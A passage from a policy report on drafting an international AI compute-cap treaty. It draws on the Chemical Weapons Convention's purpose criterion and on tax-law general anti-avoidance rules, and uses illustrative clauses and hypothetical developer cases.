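possible structures. If one also counts ring-shaped chains and salts, the number has no theoretical limit. Russia's narrower version of the same two families covered seven structures in all. Critics of the joint proposal objected that some of its chemicals might not be very toxic, and also that two families might still not be enough.

Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that the amendment would leave out another Novichok family that a published book had already described. On August 20, less than eleven weeks after the amendment took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight to Moscow. The OPCW (2020) confirmed that he had been exposed to a nerve agent structurally similar to two of the amendment's new entries but absent from every schedule. Maire (2022), in a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly,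 counted five separate tests that found a substance of this kind. The OPCW's public summary does not give the poison's structure, so it does not show whether the poison belonged to the family that Costanzi and Koblentz had named.

The Russian foreign ministry, quoted by the state news outlet Sputnik (2020), dismissed the finding as part of a conspiracy and said that the substance was not on the list. Its absence from the list did not affect whether using it was legal. The remark fits a habit of emphasising the schedules at the expense of the purpose criterion, which The Trench had described two years earlier.

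The criterion thus made three poisonings with unlisted agents unlawful on the day they happened, and nobody could defend them by arguing that the agents were not on the list. But it did not prevent the poisonings or settle who was responsible. Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia in October 2021. According to Kelle, Russia replied with a long compilation of documents that did not answer them. A month later 55 states repeated the request, and by early 2022 they had not taken it further.

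Before the amendment, the OPCW also lacked basic knowledge about the agents. In 2018, its scientific advisers found almost no reliable public data on their toxicity, treatment or detection. Adding the chemicals to the schedules prompted laboratories to validate data for identifying them. A general prohibition applies to an unknown poison immediately, but it does not give inspectors the means to recognise it.

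### Chemicals that act on the central nervous system

Permitted purposes can be as contentious as lists. The longest dispute concerns drugs such as fentanyl, a powerful painkiller that can make people unconscious and stop their breathing. Some governments saw a use for such drugs in policing. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-type aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died.

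Article II permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". A government that wants to use an incapacitating drug can argue from the word "including" that law enforcement is wider than riot control and may involve other chemicals. Opponents can reply that Article II defines riot control agents narrowly, as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. They can add that the types and quantities of chemicals must still suit the purpose, and that a drug is unsuitable for rescuing hostages if nobody can control the dose in a crowded room.

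Pearson reported concern that work on "non-lethal" chemical weapons could seriously erode the treaty. In December 2021, its member states voted, over Russia's opposition, to adopt an understanding that using aerosolised drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the treaty's permitted purpose of law enforcement. The decision came 24 years after the treaty took effect and covers only aerosolised use. Blum, in Reinhold and colleagues, expects that states may still develop incapacitating agents and present the work as research into medicines or riot control.

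The dispute concerned only one of the four exceptions, a seven-word item, but its loose wording was enough to make parties disagree about a whole class of weapons.

### An AI counterpart

No published AI treaty has a complete version of this criterion. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) leaves each state free to regulate AI by area of use, but puts no such test in the treaty. MIRI's draft, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, comes closer. It allows the Executive Council to approve, by a two-thirds majority, exceptions for "safety evaluations, self‑driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. These exceptions can cover training above 10^24 FLOP. They work like permitted purposes, except that a developer needs approval first.

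A full counterpart also needs a limit on scope. Article II applies only to toxic chemicals, and a chemical is toxic regardless of how anyone intends to use it. An AI model has no comparable property that anyone can establish before training. Without a limit, the clause would require every student training a model on a laptop to show a permitted purpose. The invented clause below uses MIRI's reporting threshold as the limit. Both the clause and the analysis that follows are illustrative, except where an author is named.

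> No party shall train an AI model with more than 10^22 FLOP, keep such a model, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do either, except for a permitted purpose, and only as long as the kind and amount of training are consistent with that purpose. No one may train a model of any size for a forbidden purpose.

The forbidden aims might be superintelligence and weapons of mass destruction. The permitted purposes might include named applications such as weather forecasting, research in a stated scientific field, and safety tests of existing models. The hardest choice is whether to permit general-purpose assistants, because most large developers are building them.

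To apply the "types and quantities" criterion to AI, inspectors could compare a training run with its declared purpose. The table shows this comparison for a developer that says it is training a weather model.

| Evidence | Fits the declared purpose | Calls for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Measurements and simulations of the atmosphere | Large amounts of computer code or chat transcripts |
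| Computation | About what similar forecasting models took | Hundreds of times more |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for accurate forecasts | Rewards for breaking into computer networks |
| Chips for running the model | Enough for regular forecasts | Enough to run thousands of copies all day |

MIRI's draft would already give inspectors much of this evidence, because it requires developers of reported runs to estimate the computation, supply their code and allow supervised access to the data.

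A dataset can reveal a model's purpose even when the computation is trivial. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset made for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. It also reports that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. No plausible compute cap would apply to such systems. A purpose criterion could cover them if the parties added military targeting to the forbidden purposes, but states with armed forces may be unwilling to do that.

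The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers, recommends drawing up a comparable list of warning signs for the misuse of AI in chemistry. The signs it suggests include making toxic chemicals without a legitimate context and sending unusual queries to services that plan chemical syntheses. Officials can use such signs to decide whom to ask for an explanation, but not as proof of intent.

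Judging an amount of compute against its purpose has an advantage over a fixed cap, because the permitted amount can shrink as methods improve, whereas a fixed cap would allow more capable models. Suppose a good weather model takes 2 x 10^22 FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of three a year. After three years the same model should take about 7.4 x 10^20 FLOP, and a developer that still asked for 2 x 10^22 would have to explain why. But the developer may answer that it wants better forecasts, and for some purposes developers could always give that kind of answer.

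In chemistry, most permitted uses have a natural limit. A laboratory that tests protective masks, for example, does not need tonnes of nerve agent. A developer of general assistants can put ten or even a hundred times more computation to good use, because a more capable assistant serves the declared purpose better. The quantity test can therefore compare the amount used with the amount needed for a named application, but it has very little basis for doing so for a general assistant.

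### Models without a single purpose

Many chemicals, like general-purpose AI models, have several uses. The convention's purpose criterion still works because it can be applied to a particular batch. Chlorine at a waterworks, for example, has to be diverted before it can be used as a weapon, which leaves the waterworks with less. A general-purpose model doesn't have to be diverted, because the same copy can help a nurse and later a poisoner.

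The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such systems can already give instructions for obtaining and making pathogens and toxins, and can help users troubleshoot laboratory errors, although their developers did not build them for that purpose. In Reinhold and colleagues, Blum gives the example of a user who asks how to spray a field with as little pesticide as possible. The user might be a farmer or a terrorist planning to spread a chemical agent. If the person answering the question cannot tell which, an inspector reading the developer's business plan months earlier cannot either.

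A drafter could leave general assistants off the list of permitted purposes, but the clause would then forbid nearly all large language models. Some supporters of a treaty may want that, though they could get the same result more openly with a lower cap. Adding assistants to the list would repeat the problem with the law enforcement exemption on a much larger scale, since almost any training run can be described as work on an assistant. A compromise would permit assistants up to a stated amount of computation or level of ability, which would bring back the cap or the equivalent-capability clause.

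The criterion is more useful after general training, when a developer adapts a model to a particular job. Further training on virus design or attacking power grids has a recognisable subject, and the developer has to choose the data for it. Even then, a company building defences may use much of the same material as an attacker.

### Danger without intent

A criterion based on intention alone would miss the accidental superintelligence that MIRI's drafters fear. Accidents are less of a concern under the chemical treaty, which has a provision for them. A plant that makes a weapon-grade chemical as an unavoidable by-product is not classified as a weapons facility if the chemical is at most 3% of the output and the plant is open to inspection. The operator can destroy the by-product afterwards, but a developer cannot count on destroying a model that someone has already copied. MIRI's drafters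 would not accept even a single failure with a superintelligent model.

Gupta and Reddie address this problem by defining AI weaponisation in two alternative ways, as "intentional employment or objective immediate capability". The first distinguishes a terrorist from a toxicologist. But they consider intent hard to prove and insufficient for prevention, so under the second, a system that can design new pathogens counts as weaponised whatever its developer intended. This closes the gap in principle, but it makes the outcome depend on capability tests, which have margins of error and produce results late.

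The words "as long as" partly help even without such tests. Under the invented clause, a developer with innocent aims still commits a breach if the training does not fit the declared purpose. This would cover a careless company that trained its weather model on much of the internet in the hope of better forecasts, but not a developer whose training looked normal and produced a model far more capable than anyone expected.

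### Safety research as an excuse

A government that wants to keep building powerful models has an obvious purpose to declare, which is safety research. Safety researchers need models to study, and they can reasonably argue that small ones do not show the behaviour that worries them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder version of this problem, because work on masks and antidotes requires real poison. It limits the exception for such work to purposes "directly related" to protection, keeps the amounts small and requires governments to declare each year's plans in advance.

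The Convention's limit on amounts transfers badly to AI. A laboratory can study a few grams of a nerve agent without holding enough to use in war, but it cannot study a very capable model in a similarly small amount. A single set of weights carries the full hazard and can be copied any number of times. An exception for safety should therefore cover the study of existing models but not the training of more capable ones. Researchers would lose some useful experiments, but governments could no longer call a race for capability a safety programme.

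MIRI's draft relies on a vote instead. No state can declare its own run a safety evaluation, because ten of the council's 15 members would have to agree if all of them voted. This is stricter than Article II, under which each government applies the permitted purposes for itself and others may object later. It also invites bargaining, since a state that wants an exception can trade votes with another state.

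### Assuming the aim

The deeming clause in MIRI's draft is meant to avoid the need to prove intent by treating an unauthorised breach of the Article IV limits as an attempt at superintelligence. It forbids no additional training runs, because it applies only to development that Article IV already makes unlawful. Any gap in the numerical limit is therefore also a gap in the clause. The clause would cover a run of 1.1 x 10^24 FLOP for a harmless purpose, but not a run of 9 x 10^23 FLOP by a team that openly hopes to build superintelligence, if that team followed the reporting rules. Article I, which forbids seeking superintelligence, would cover the second run, but only with actual evidence of the aim.

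The assumption makes a breach more serious, because it can lead to the Protective Actions in Article XII. There is a decent argument for this: a government caught with a secret run could otherwise spend months insisting that the run was only for climate modelling, and MIRI believes such a delay could be fatal. The assumption also gives developers a strong reason to apply for permission first.

But it makes mistakes more serious without improving the evidence. Suppose ten unauthorised runs exceed the cap and only one is a real attempt at superintelligence. Stopping all ten simply enforces the cap. Treating all ten as grounds for sabotage or a military strike would be a mistake in nine cases, and the requirement that such action be necessary and proportionate would have to prevent those mistakes.

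Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention achieves a similar practical result without a legal fiction. If a laboratory holds half a tonne of nerve agent for testing masks, the stock is unlawful because the amount does not fit the purpose. Nobody needs to assume that the director was planning a war, and the laboratory can still explain what happened when others decide how to respond. An AI treaty could likewise treat a mismatch between training and declared purpose as a breach in itself.

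A presumption would add more if something other than the cap triggered it. For example, a treaty could presume a forbidden aim when a developer hides a run, falsifies its description of the training data or moves the work after inspectors ask about it. Unlike a large number of operations, such conduct is evidence of a guilty purpose, and it can occur below the cap. The developer should be able to rebut the presumption with records made before the dispute began, which a real weather project would have in large numbers.

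### Case A under a purpose criterion

The developer in Case A used 6 x 10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap. The deeming clause therefore does not apply, even though the model matched an older one that used 10^25 FLOP. Under the invented clause, the answer depends on facts not included in the case.

If internal plans show that the developer set out to build superintelligence and saw this model as a step towards it, the training was unlawful from the start. Inspectors could have stopped it before it used any computation, whereas a test of the finished model can only happen after training. Aiming to match the older model would not by itself make the training unlawful, unless the parties had also forbidden that aim.

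If the developer declared a narrow application, inspectors would compare the training run with others for the same application. A model declared for weather forecasting that matches a leading general model has almost certainly been trained on data that doesn't fit that purpose. The mismatch would be a breach even if nobody could prove a motive.

The most likely case is a company that wanted a good assistant, trained it in the usual way and got a better one than it expected. If building assistants is a permitted purpose, the training was lawful, because the company used a modest amount of computation and really did intend to build an assistant.

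The company's position can still change after the tests, because the invented clause covers keeping a model as well as making one. The chemical and biological conventions treat weapons the same way. Once the company knows what the model can do, it needs a permitted purpose for keeping it, and can hardly claim a month later that the ability was a surprise. But it could still truthfully say that its purpose is "a good assistant", and that purpose would be permitted unless the parties had set a limit on how capable an assistant may be.

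## Anti-avoidance rules in tax law and what they would do for a compute cap

A company that only wants to build a good assistant has a lawful aim under most versions of a purpose criterion, but it can still arrange its work so that a compute cap does not apply, for instance by splitting one project into two training runs. Tax authorities have dealt with similar avoidance for about a century, and many countries now have a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) against it. Prebble, in *General anti-avoidance rules*, collects more than sixty of these rules and thinks they may be the most intractable provisions in any statute book.

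### Evasion, avoidance and planning

Tax evasion means hiding or misstating facts, as when a shopkeeper leaves cash sales out of the accounts. Tax avoidance means reporting the facts truthfully but arranging them to escape a tax that the law was meant to impose. Ordinary planning also reduces tax, but through a choice that the law accepts or encourages, such as saving in a pension. Kujinga (2014), in *Factors that limit the efficacy of general anti-avoidance rules*, uses "avoidance" to cover ordinary planning as well, and places both on a continuum from permissible to impermissible. An arrangement is permissible if it fits the purpose of the statute, but he finds the line between permissible and impermissible arrangements unclear.

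The same distinctions apply to a compute cap. A developer who trains a model on undeclared chips in a secret building is evading the cap. The cap already forbids this, so another clause would add little. A developer who declares every run but divides the work so that no run exceeds the cap is avoiding it. A developer who trains a small model because a small one meets its needs is planning within the limit.

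### Two judgments from 1935

In May 1935 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a case about the Duke of Westminster's gardener. The Duke had signed deeds promising his staff yearly payments, which he could deduct from his taxable income, unlike wages. The staff kept working for him, and the payments largely replaced their wages. The tax authority argued that the payments were wages under another name, and lost. The court held that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. Duff's *The Supreme Court of Canada and the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* describes the resulting approach, under which tax depends on a transaction's legal character, regardless of its economic substance and even if its only purpose is to save tax.

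Four months earlier, the US Supreme Court had ruled against the taxpayer in *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another business. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. To owe only the lower tax on a capital gain, she created a new company, moved the shares into it under the rules for corporate reorganisations, dissolved it within days and sold the shares. Each step matched the words of the statute. The Court agreed that taxpayers may use lawful means to reduce their taxes, but held that this was not the kind of reorganisation Congress had meant, because the new company did no business and existed only to pass on the shares.

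A judge following the Westminster approach would treat the two runs in Case B as separate and lawful, at 8 x 10^23 FLOP each, while one following *Gregory* might hold that the treaty's word "run" covers the pair. A GAAR requires judges to look beyond the legal form, so the result depends less on which tradition they were trained in.

### The four elements

Canada's GAAR, section 245 of the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985), shows the usual structure. It applies if there is:

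- an arrangement, which can be a single transaction or a series of them;
- a benefit, such as a reduction or delay of tax;
- a purpose of obtaining that benefit;
- an abuse, meaning that the result defeats the aim of the provisions the taxpayer relied on.

Tax officials can deal with a scheme whose steps are harmless individually because they can look at all the steps together. To identify a tax benefit, they usually have to compare what the taxpayer did with what it would otherwise have done, and the taxpayer often disagrees with their comparison.

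Some early general anti-avoidance rules left out the fourth element, abuse. According to Kujinga, a South African provision of 1941 let officials disregard any transaction carried out for the purpose of avoiding tax, and an Australian one declared such arrangements "absolutely void". Nearly everyone who reduces their tax does so on purpose, so both rules covered sensible planning as well as shams. In response, courts read them narrowly. The South African authorities used theirs in only one major case, which they lost, and Australia replaced its rule in 1981 after a series of court defeats. A drafter who omits the abuse element to strengthen a clause may therefore make it less effective.

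The abuse element is hard to prove because someone must establish what the law was for. Canadian courts first identify the aim of the relevant provisions and then decide whether the transaction frustrates it. Kujinga recounts that in 2001 a Canadian court required the policy behind the provisions to be "clear and unambiguous" before it would find abuse. The tax authority then lost several cases because it could not prove a policy that clear. A treaty could avoid much of this trouble by stating the purpose of its compute cap.

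### How the designs differ

| Design | Purpose test | What makes the arrangement abusive | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, until 2024 | Saving tax is the primary purpose | It defeats the aim of the provisions | No penalty of its own |
| Canada, since 2024 | Saving tax is one of the main purposes | The same, and a serious lack of economic substance points to abuse | 25% penalty if undisclosed |
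| United Kingdom | Saving tax is the main purpose or one of them | Nobody could reasonably regard it as reasonable | Independent advisory panel |
| United States, economic substance doctrine | No substantial purpose apart from federal income tax | No meaningful change in economic position apart from that tax | Failing either test is enough |
| EU directive, Article 6 | Saving tax is the main purpose or one of them | It defeats the aim of the law and is not genuine | Minimum standard for every member state |
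| Tax treaties, principal purpose test | The treaty benefit is one of the principal purposes | Assumed, unless granting the benefit fits the treaty's aim | Removes the treaty benefit |

Canada changed its purpose test because companies with a real business project could escape the old one. The Government of Canada's 2022 consultation paper on the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, gives the example of Canadian Pacific, which needed to raise money and borrowed it in Australian dollars for the tax advantage. The court found that the loan's primary purpose was to raise capital and that the choice of currency was not a separate transaction. According to the paper, the GAAR might have applied if the company had first taken an ordinary loan and then restructured it in the same way. In a case involving the supermarket group Loblaw,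 a judge believed that the company had misused the law but that the GAAR would still not have applied, because the company's main aim was to make money from investments.

Since 2024, under Canada's general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), a transaction that yields a tax benefit counts as avoidance if the benefit was one of its main purposes. Courts must also treat a serious lack of economic substance as an important sign of abuse. One indicator of such a lack is that the expected tax saving exceeded the expected return from everything else. Taxpayers who lose under the GAAR and did not disclose the transaction owe a penalty of 25% of the extra tax, unless they reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about a nearly identical transaction.

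Britain set out to write a narrower rule. HMRC (2018), the tax authority's official guidance, traces it to a study group that recommended targeting only abusive schemes. The *General anti-abuse rule* in the Finance Act 2013 applies only if entering into or carrying out an arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". An official's own view that the arrangement is unreasonable is not enough. Under this test, which lawyers call the double reasonableness test, a scheme falls outside the rule if two sensible tax advisers could disagree about whether it is reasonable.

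HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* explains that an independent panel approves the guidance and gives opinions on individual cases. Tax Adviser (2022) counted 19 published opinions by June 2022, at least 80% of them about contrived ways of paying employees. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) also dealt with disguised pay, and found it unreasonable both to enter into the arrangements and to carry them out. The panel's opinions therefore cover one type of scheme in detail but give much less guidance on what counts as abusive in others.

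American courts developed the economic substance doctrine, partly from *Gregory*, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. A transaction must pass both an economic test and a purpose test. It must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

Since 2019, Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive has required member states to ignore arrangements that are "not genuine", meaning those without valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. Many tax treaties adopted the principal purpose test through a multilateral agreement that took effect in 2018. Under this test, a taxpayer loses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining it was one of an arrangement's principal purposes, unless someone establishes that granting it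 fits the treaty's aim. This is probably the broadest design in the table, because the taxpayer loses the benefit if the treaty's aim is unclear.

The wording may matter less in court than the table suggests. According to a comparison published by Austaxpolicy, Canadian judges consider a transaction's economic purpose and how artificial it is, much as judges do in New Zealand, Australia and the United States.

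### Evidence from companies and courts

Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, found that corporate tax avoidance fell by a statistically and economically significant amount after countries adopted or strengthened a GAAR. Their stacked difference-in-differences design compares, for each reform, the change in tax avoidance at companies in the reforming country with the change at companies in countries that made no such reform at the time, then pools these comparisons. Early drafts, which used a simpler regression, estimated that the tax rate companies report rose by two percentage points or more, so a company with profits of $100 million would pay at least $2 million more.

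The fall occurred under both conventional GAARs and rules based on economic substance, and at both domestic and multinational companies. It was largest among companies that had avoided the most tax before the reform, and in countries where the taxpayer has the burden of proof. This last result is useful to a treaty drafter because a treaty can set the burden of proof.

The finding was not a given. A draft of the study, *The general anti-avoidance rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2020), listed reasons to expect no effect. Courts might block the rule, as Poland's constitutional court did in 2004, a year after the country's rule took effect. Aggressive companies might add extra schemes so that they had something to give up in negotiations. In a poll by the accounting firm EY, 30% of participants said they did not consider the GAAR in managing their tax risks.

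The study cannot separate abusive schemes that companies dropped from legitimate plans they were afraid to carry out, since both raise the tax rate a company reports. Governments also choose when to adopt a GAAR, and may tighten enforcement in other ways at the same time. The difference between deterring abusive and legitimate plans matters a great deal for a compute cap, because a clause that stopped only harmless projects would still reduce the number of runs just under the limit.

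Cowx and Kerr also studied how these rules affect foreign investment. *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment* examines 12 adoptions or reforms of GAARs in OECD and G20 countries, following investment for two years before and after each. Growth in foreign investment was 9.7 to 11.6 percentage points lower than in countries that had not made the change. If investment would otherwise have grown by 15%, it would have grown by about 3% to 5%. The effect was concentrated in countries with low tax rates, whose investors tend to be the most mobile. Its size is uncertain because the study covers only 12 events. AI developers are mobile too, and some would presumably prefer a country without an anti-circumvention clause.

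Hwong and Li (2020), in *GAAR in Action*, analysed judgments from Australia, Canada and New Zealand using the tax scholar Tim Edgar's classification of tax avoidance. Edgar distinguishes between creating a tax attribute such as a paper loss, trading one with somebody who can use it, and substituting a lightly taxed form for a heavily taxed one that has much the same economic result. The statistics modestly supported his claim that judges are less able to recognise avoidance when it involves substitution. They also gave some support to adding an economic substance test to Canada's GAAR, which Canada did four years later.

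The Duke of Westminster's payments were a substitution, and Case B looks like one too, because the developer uses two permitted models in place of one forbidden model. If the finding carries over, Case B is the kind of dispute that judges handle worst. But decided cases leave out the schemes that companies abandoned, settled or hid, so they do not show how often a GAAR works.

Kujinga's study is a legal analysis of three countries, without statistics, and is useful for explaining why general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) fail. He names six limits, including the lack of an agreed definition of abuse, disputable signs of abuse, hostile judges and aggressive taxpayers. South Africa long relied on whether a transaction was abnormal, and two official commissions warned that a scheme could become normal if enough people used it. Australia's rule depends on a scheme's dominant purpose, and similar-looking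 cases have been decided differently. One company put a large sum into a profitable deposit in the Cook Islands and lost its tax benefit because it had chosen that way of investing for tax reasons. Another chose a form of finance because it was cheaper after tax, and kept its benefit.

Canadian government figures suggest that a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) can still be useful. Between 1988 and March 2021, officials considered applying Canada's GAAR in about 1,600 cases and did so in roughly four-fifths of them, half the time only as a fallback argument. Over six years they used it to assess $4.1 billion in tax, though the government expects to collect less. In about 29% of the GAAR cases the government has lost since 2005, the court found that the transaction was not an avoidance transaction, usually because its primary purpose was something other than tax.

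### A clause for a compute cap

The clause below is invented. It translates the four elements for a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run.

> 1. An arrangement circumvents the training limit if:
>
> (a) it consists of one or more steps, including any choice about how to divide, time, locate or count training;
>
> (b) it keeps a system within the limit, although the system would have exceeded the limit if all the computation used to build it had counted as one run;
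>
> (c) staying within the limit was one of its main purposes; and
>
> (d) it defeats the aim of the limit, which is to prevent anyone from gaining the abilities that a larger run would give.
>
> 2. The technical body shall treat the computation in such an arrangement as one training run.

The word "choice" in (a) addresses the Canadian Pacific problem. Canada considered adding the word to its definition of a transaction in a consultation paper, but its 2024 law lowered the purpose threshold instead. A compute cap needs both the word and the lower threshold, because almost every training project has a genuine commercial or scientific aim, and the avoidance lies in how the developer organises the project.

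Paragraph (b) sets the comparison used to decide whether there is a benefit, and it covers several gaps in an ordinary FLOP count. For example, if a developer used 7 x 10^23 FLOP for the main run and another 7 x 10^23 to generate the training text, the total would be 1.4 x 10^24, and the system would have a benefit under the clause.

### Case B under the clause

In Case B, there is an arrangement, because building one system from two separately trained models is a choice about how to divide training. There is also a benefit, because the system took 1.6 x 10^24 FLOP and the cap would have stopped a single run at 10^24 FLOP.

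The purpose is harder to establish. A message in which a manager tells the team to split the run "to stay legal" would settle it, but well-advised developers will not write one. Canada's comparison of the tax saving with the other returns suggests a better test. If a single run would have cost $3 million, and the two runs cost $4 million and produce a slightly worse system, the split loses money apart from the cap, so the cap is the likely reason for it. If the split saved $1 million because each half could run on a smaller cluster, the developer would probably have chosen it without any cap.

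The outcome would often depend on which test the clause followed. Under Canada's old test, a developer who mainly wanted a working product could escape the rule. Under Britain's, the developer would only need to show that a reasonable engineer might build a system this way, and engineers do combine separately trained models for good reasons. The American test would allow the split if the developer had a substantial engineering purpose and the split also changed something besides the compute count. A clause modelled on the principal purpose test would probably cover the pair of models if avoiding the cap was one of two or three important reasons for the split.

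South Africa's experience is a warning for a compute cap. Once a cap exists, many developers might build systems from parts that each fit under it. Within a few years this would be standard engineering, and a developer accused of circumvention could truthfully say it had followed normal practice.

Even a developer who split the run because of the cap could argue under (d) that two models of 8 x 10^23 FLOP do not necessarily have the abilities of one model trained with 1.6 x 10^24. Running them together may add little if both learned much the same things, but the pair may come close to the larger model in both fields if one was trained on computer code and the other on biology. The technical body would have to test the combined system, with the same margin-of-error problems as under an equivalent-capability clause. A drafter could avoid this by stating the aim as a limit on the total computation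 that may go into any one system. That clause would be easier to apply, but it would sometimes forbid pairs that are no more dangerous than either model alone.

### Adding up linked runs

A specific rule may settle Case B without any inquiry into purpose. Canada's tax act, for example, requires financial institutions to report international money transfers of $10,000 or more. Two or more smaller transfers within 24 hours count as a single transaction if they total at least $10,000 and the institution knows that they are by or for the same client. Nobody has to prove that the client split the money to avoid a report. The act exempts some senders with innocent reasons to make many payments, such as pension funds and hospitals, when the transfers go to two or more recipients.

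An equivalent rule for training might count two runs as one if the same developer controls both, they take place within 12 months of each other, and the resulting models operate as one system. The two runs in Case B would then count as a single run over the cap, whatever the developer's reasons. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would already have the compute figures for both runs from the developer's advance reports and would only need to ask how the developer meant to use the models.

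If the rule were extended slightly to cover repeated training of the same model, it would also prevent the series of post-training runs that MIRI's draft does not rule out. Two runs of 9 x 10^22 FLOP total 1.8 x 10^23 FLOP, which is over the post-training limit, so the developer would have to stop after the first run instead of doing ten.

The main drafting task is to define a link. If "operate as one system" includes any program that calls two models, an assistant that uses a separate speech recogniser could breach the cap because the compute for both models would be added together. A list of exceptions, like Canada's, could exempt components with a narrow function. If the definition is too narrow, developers will design around it, for instance by having the models exchange text through a third program.

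Every number in the rule also creates a new limit that people can plan around. A client can wait 25 hours before sending the second transfer, and a developer can wait 13 months before starting the second run. Two companies with no common owner can each train a model and license it to a third company, which combines the two. The general clause would help in these cases, since a 13-month delay with no engineering reason is good evidence of purpose. The three-company case would still be difficult, because if the two developers had no common plan, only the third company's choice is suspicious, and that company can say it bought two lawful products.

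When a statute contains both detailed rules and a general anti-avoidance rule, judges may conclude that anything outside the detailed rules is allowed, and hesitate to use the general rule to override the text. A treaty should therefore say that the linked-runs rule does not limit the general clause.

### Case A and efficient methods

The developer in Case A used 6 x 10^23 FLOP to match a model that had taken 10^25. Under the invented clause the developer gained no benefit, because the total computation that went into its model was below the cap, so there is no need to consider its purpose.

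To cover Case A, a drafter could change the comparison in (b) to use the amount of computation the system would have needed with the methods in use when the treaty was signed. If the older model dates from that time, that amount is about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap. The new model would then have a benefit, and the outcome would depend on purpose.

But purpose is a poor way to separate lawful efficient methods from unlawful ones. Developers would look for a method that uses a seventeenth of the computation even without a cap, because it would save most of their computing bill. A cap would give every leading developer a second reason, since efficiency would be the only lawful way to build something better. Two companies could use the same method and get the same model, equally dangerous in both cases, and one might be in breach because an executive had written that better methods would "get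 us past the cap".

Tax law would not normally treat this as avoidance. A driver who buys a car that needs half as much petrol pays half as much fuel tax, and no GAAR applies, because the tax is on petrol and the driver really does use less of it. The developer in Case A likewise used less computation, and Heim and Koessler take the same view of efficiency gains. The comparison is imperfect, because a government that taxes fuel is usually pleased when people save it, whereas treaty drafters would be alarmed by the developer's saving. Their problem is that the cap measures computation rather than capability, and they can address it by lowering the cap or adding an equivalent-capability clause, neither of which requires proof that the developer behaved badly.

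Some versions of Case A would be avoidance. Suppose an affiliated company had spent 5 x 10^24 FLOP running a large older model to write the new model's training text, and the official count left this out. The new model would then have taken 5.6 x 10^24 FLOP in total, with 89% of it uncounted. The unamended clause would cover this if the cap was one of the main reasons for the arrangement. The developer's claim to have found a more efficient method would be largely false, since most of the computation had been shifted to the affiliate rather than saved.

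### Why a model differs from a tax bill

A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) usually works by having officials recalculate the tax owed. Under Canada's act, they must determine the tax consequences as is reasonable to deny the benefit. A company can complete an abusive reorganisation, file its return and receive a new assessment years later. It then owes roughly what it would have owed anyway, with interest and perhaps a penalty, so the treasury loses little by the delay. Because the usual result is only a corrected bill, tax law can also be vaguer than would be easy to justify in a ban.

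Paragraph 2 of the invented clause imitates this remedy by counting the two runs in Case B as one run of 1.6 x 10^24 FLOP, but correcting the record does not remove the models. The technical body could deduct the excess 6 x 10^23 FLOP from the developer's allowance for the following year, which would be a real penalty, but the developer would still have the system. Case B is easier than most cases in one respect, because each model is lawful alone and the body could order the developer to stop running them together. That order would work only while nobody else held copies of both.

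The clause would therefore have to operate mainly before the second run begins, which makes the Canadian penalty a better model than recalculation. The penalty applies only to transactions that the taxpayer did not disclose, so a company with a doubtful plan has a reason to disclose it. A treaty could require developers to declare any intention to combine models when they report a run, and entitle them to a binding answer before training starts. A developer that combined models without declaring it would have to prove that avoiding the cap was not one of its main reasons for doing so. Cowx and Kerr's result on the burden of proof suggests that this could make a noticeable difference, although the result comes from companies deciding how much tax risk to take.

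Tax authorities can also rely on court precedent. Canada has had 1,600 cases over 33 years, or about 50 a year, which is enough for judges to correct their mistakes, as they did after the demand for a clear and unambiguous policy. A treaty body might see only a few disputed training runs a year, each using different techniques. It would therefore have little precedent in the treaty's first years, when it would need it most. Drafters could partly make up for the lack of precedent by publishing rulings on hypothetical cases before the treaty took effect.

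A tax authority can demand documents, impose penalties and enforce judgments because the taxpayer is subject to the state's laws. Although the principal purpose test appears in treaties, a national authority still applies it to a taxpayer. Governments could gain similar powers over AI developers by putting the clause into national law, and most of the experience from tax would then apply to private companies. But if the developer is a government ministry, or a company that its government wants to protect, no higher authority will enforce the clause against it. The clause can then restrain the developer only as far as other states can hold that government to its promises.

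## Non-circumvention promises between states

Governments faced this problem in arms control long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. When one party breaks an agreement, the others depend on the objections the text allows and the responses available to them. Some agreements therefore include a general promise not to circumvent them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was also meant to cover weapons not yet invented.

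### What treaty law supplies without a clause

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules. Article 26 requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. Article 31 requires them to interpret its terms according to their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. China is a party to the convention. The United States is not, but accepts much of it as customary law, so both duties would apply to an AI treaty between the two countries even if its text did not mention them.

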